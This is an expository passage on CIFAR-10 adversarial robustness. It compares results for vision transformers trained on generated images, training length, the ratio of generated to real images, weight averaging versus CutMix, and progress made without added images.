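According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard leaves out a stronger result from 2025. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a large vision transformer with 50 million generated images and reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. They used fewer and lower-quality generated images than Bartoldson and colleagues, so more or better images can't explain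 the improvement.

Training length explains much of it. The same transformer, trained on the same 50 million images, had scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and gained 2.8 points over another 8,000, so it still had more to learn from those images after the first 2,000.

Wu, Song and colleagues also varied the share of generated images in each batch for a smaller transformer, which they tested with 40-step PGD. With CIFAR-10 photographs alone, robust accuracy was 56.85%. Using nine generated images to every photograph raised it by almost 17 points, to 73.77%, and then removing the photographs entirely lowered it by only 0.2 points, to 73.56%.

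Both of these recipes use weight averaging, and neither lists CutMix or mixup. That fits the 2021 results, in which averaging still helped when outside photographs were added but CutMix helped much less. In a 2,000-epoch run with 50 million generated images making up 80% of each batch, each generated image appears fewer than two times on average, so there is little repetition for CutMix to prevent.

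*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) has the classifier learn from the diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In CIFAR-10 tests with between zero and 50 million generated images, larger sets still helped. If the representations help even when the classifier also learns from the images, then the images don't contain everything the diffusion model learned from the photographs.

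Progress without outside or generated images has been much slower. Li and Spratling reached 51.73% with a PreAct ResNet-18 in 2023, using IDBH and weight averaging. Wang and colleagues' best network of that type in 2026, also with weight averaging, scores 51.65%. The same architecture scores 58.50% when trained with 100 million generated images. Among larger networks, the highest leaderboard score without added images is 58.09%, from a WRN-34-20. The CutMix network of 2021 scored higher, at 60.07%.
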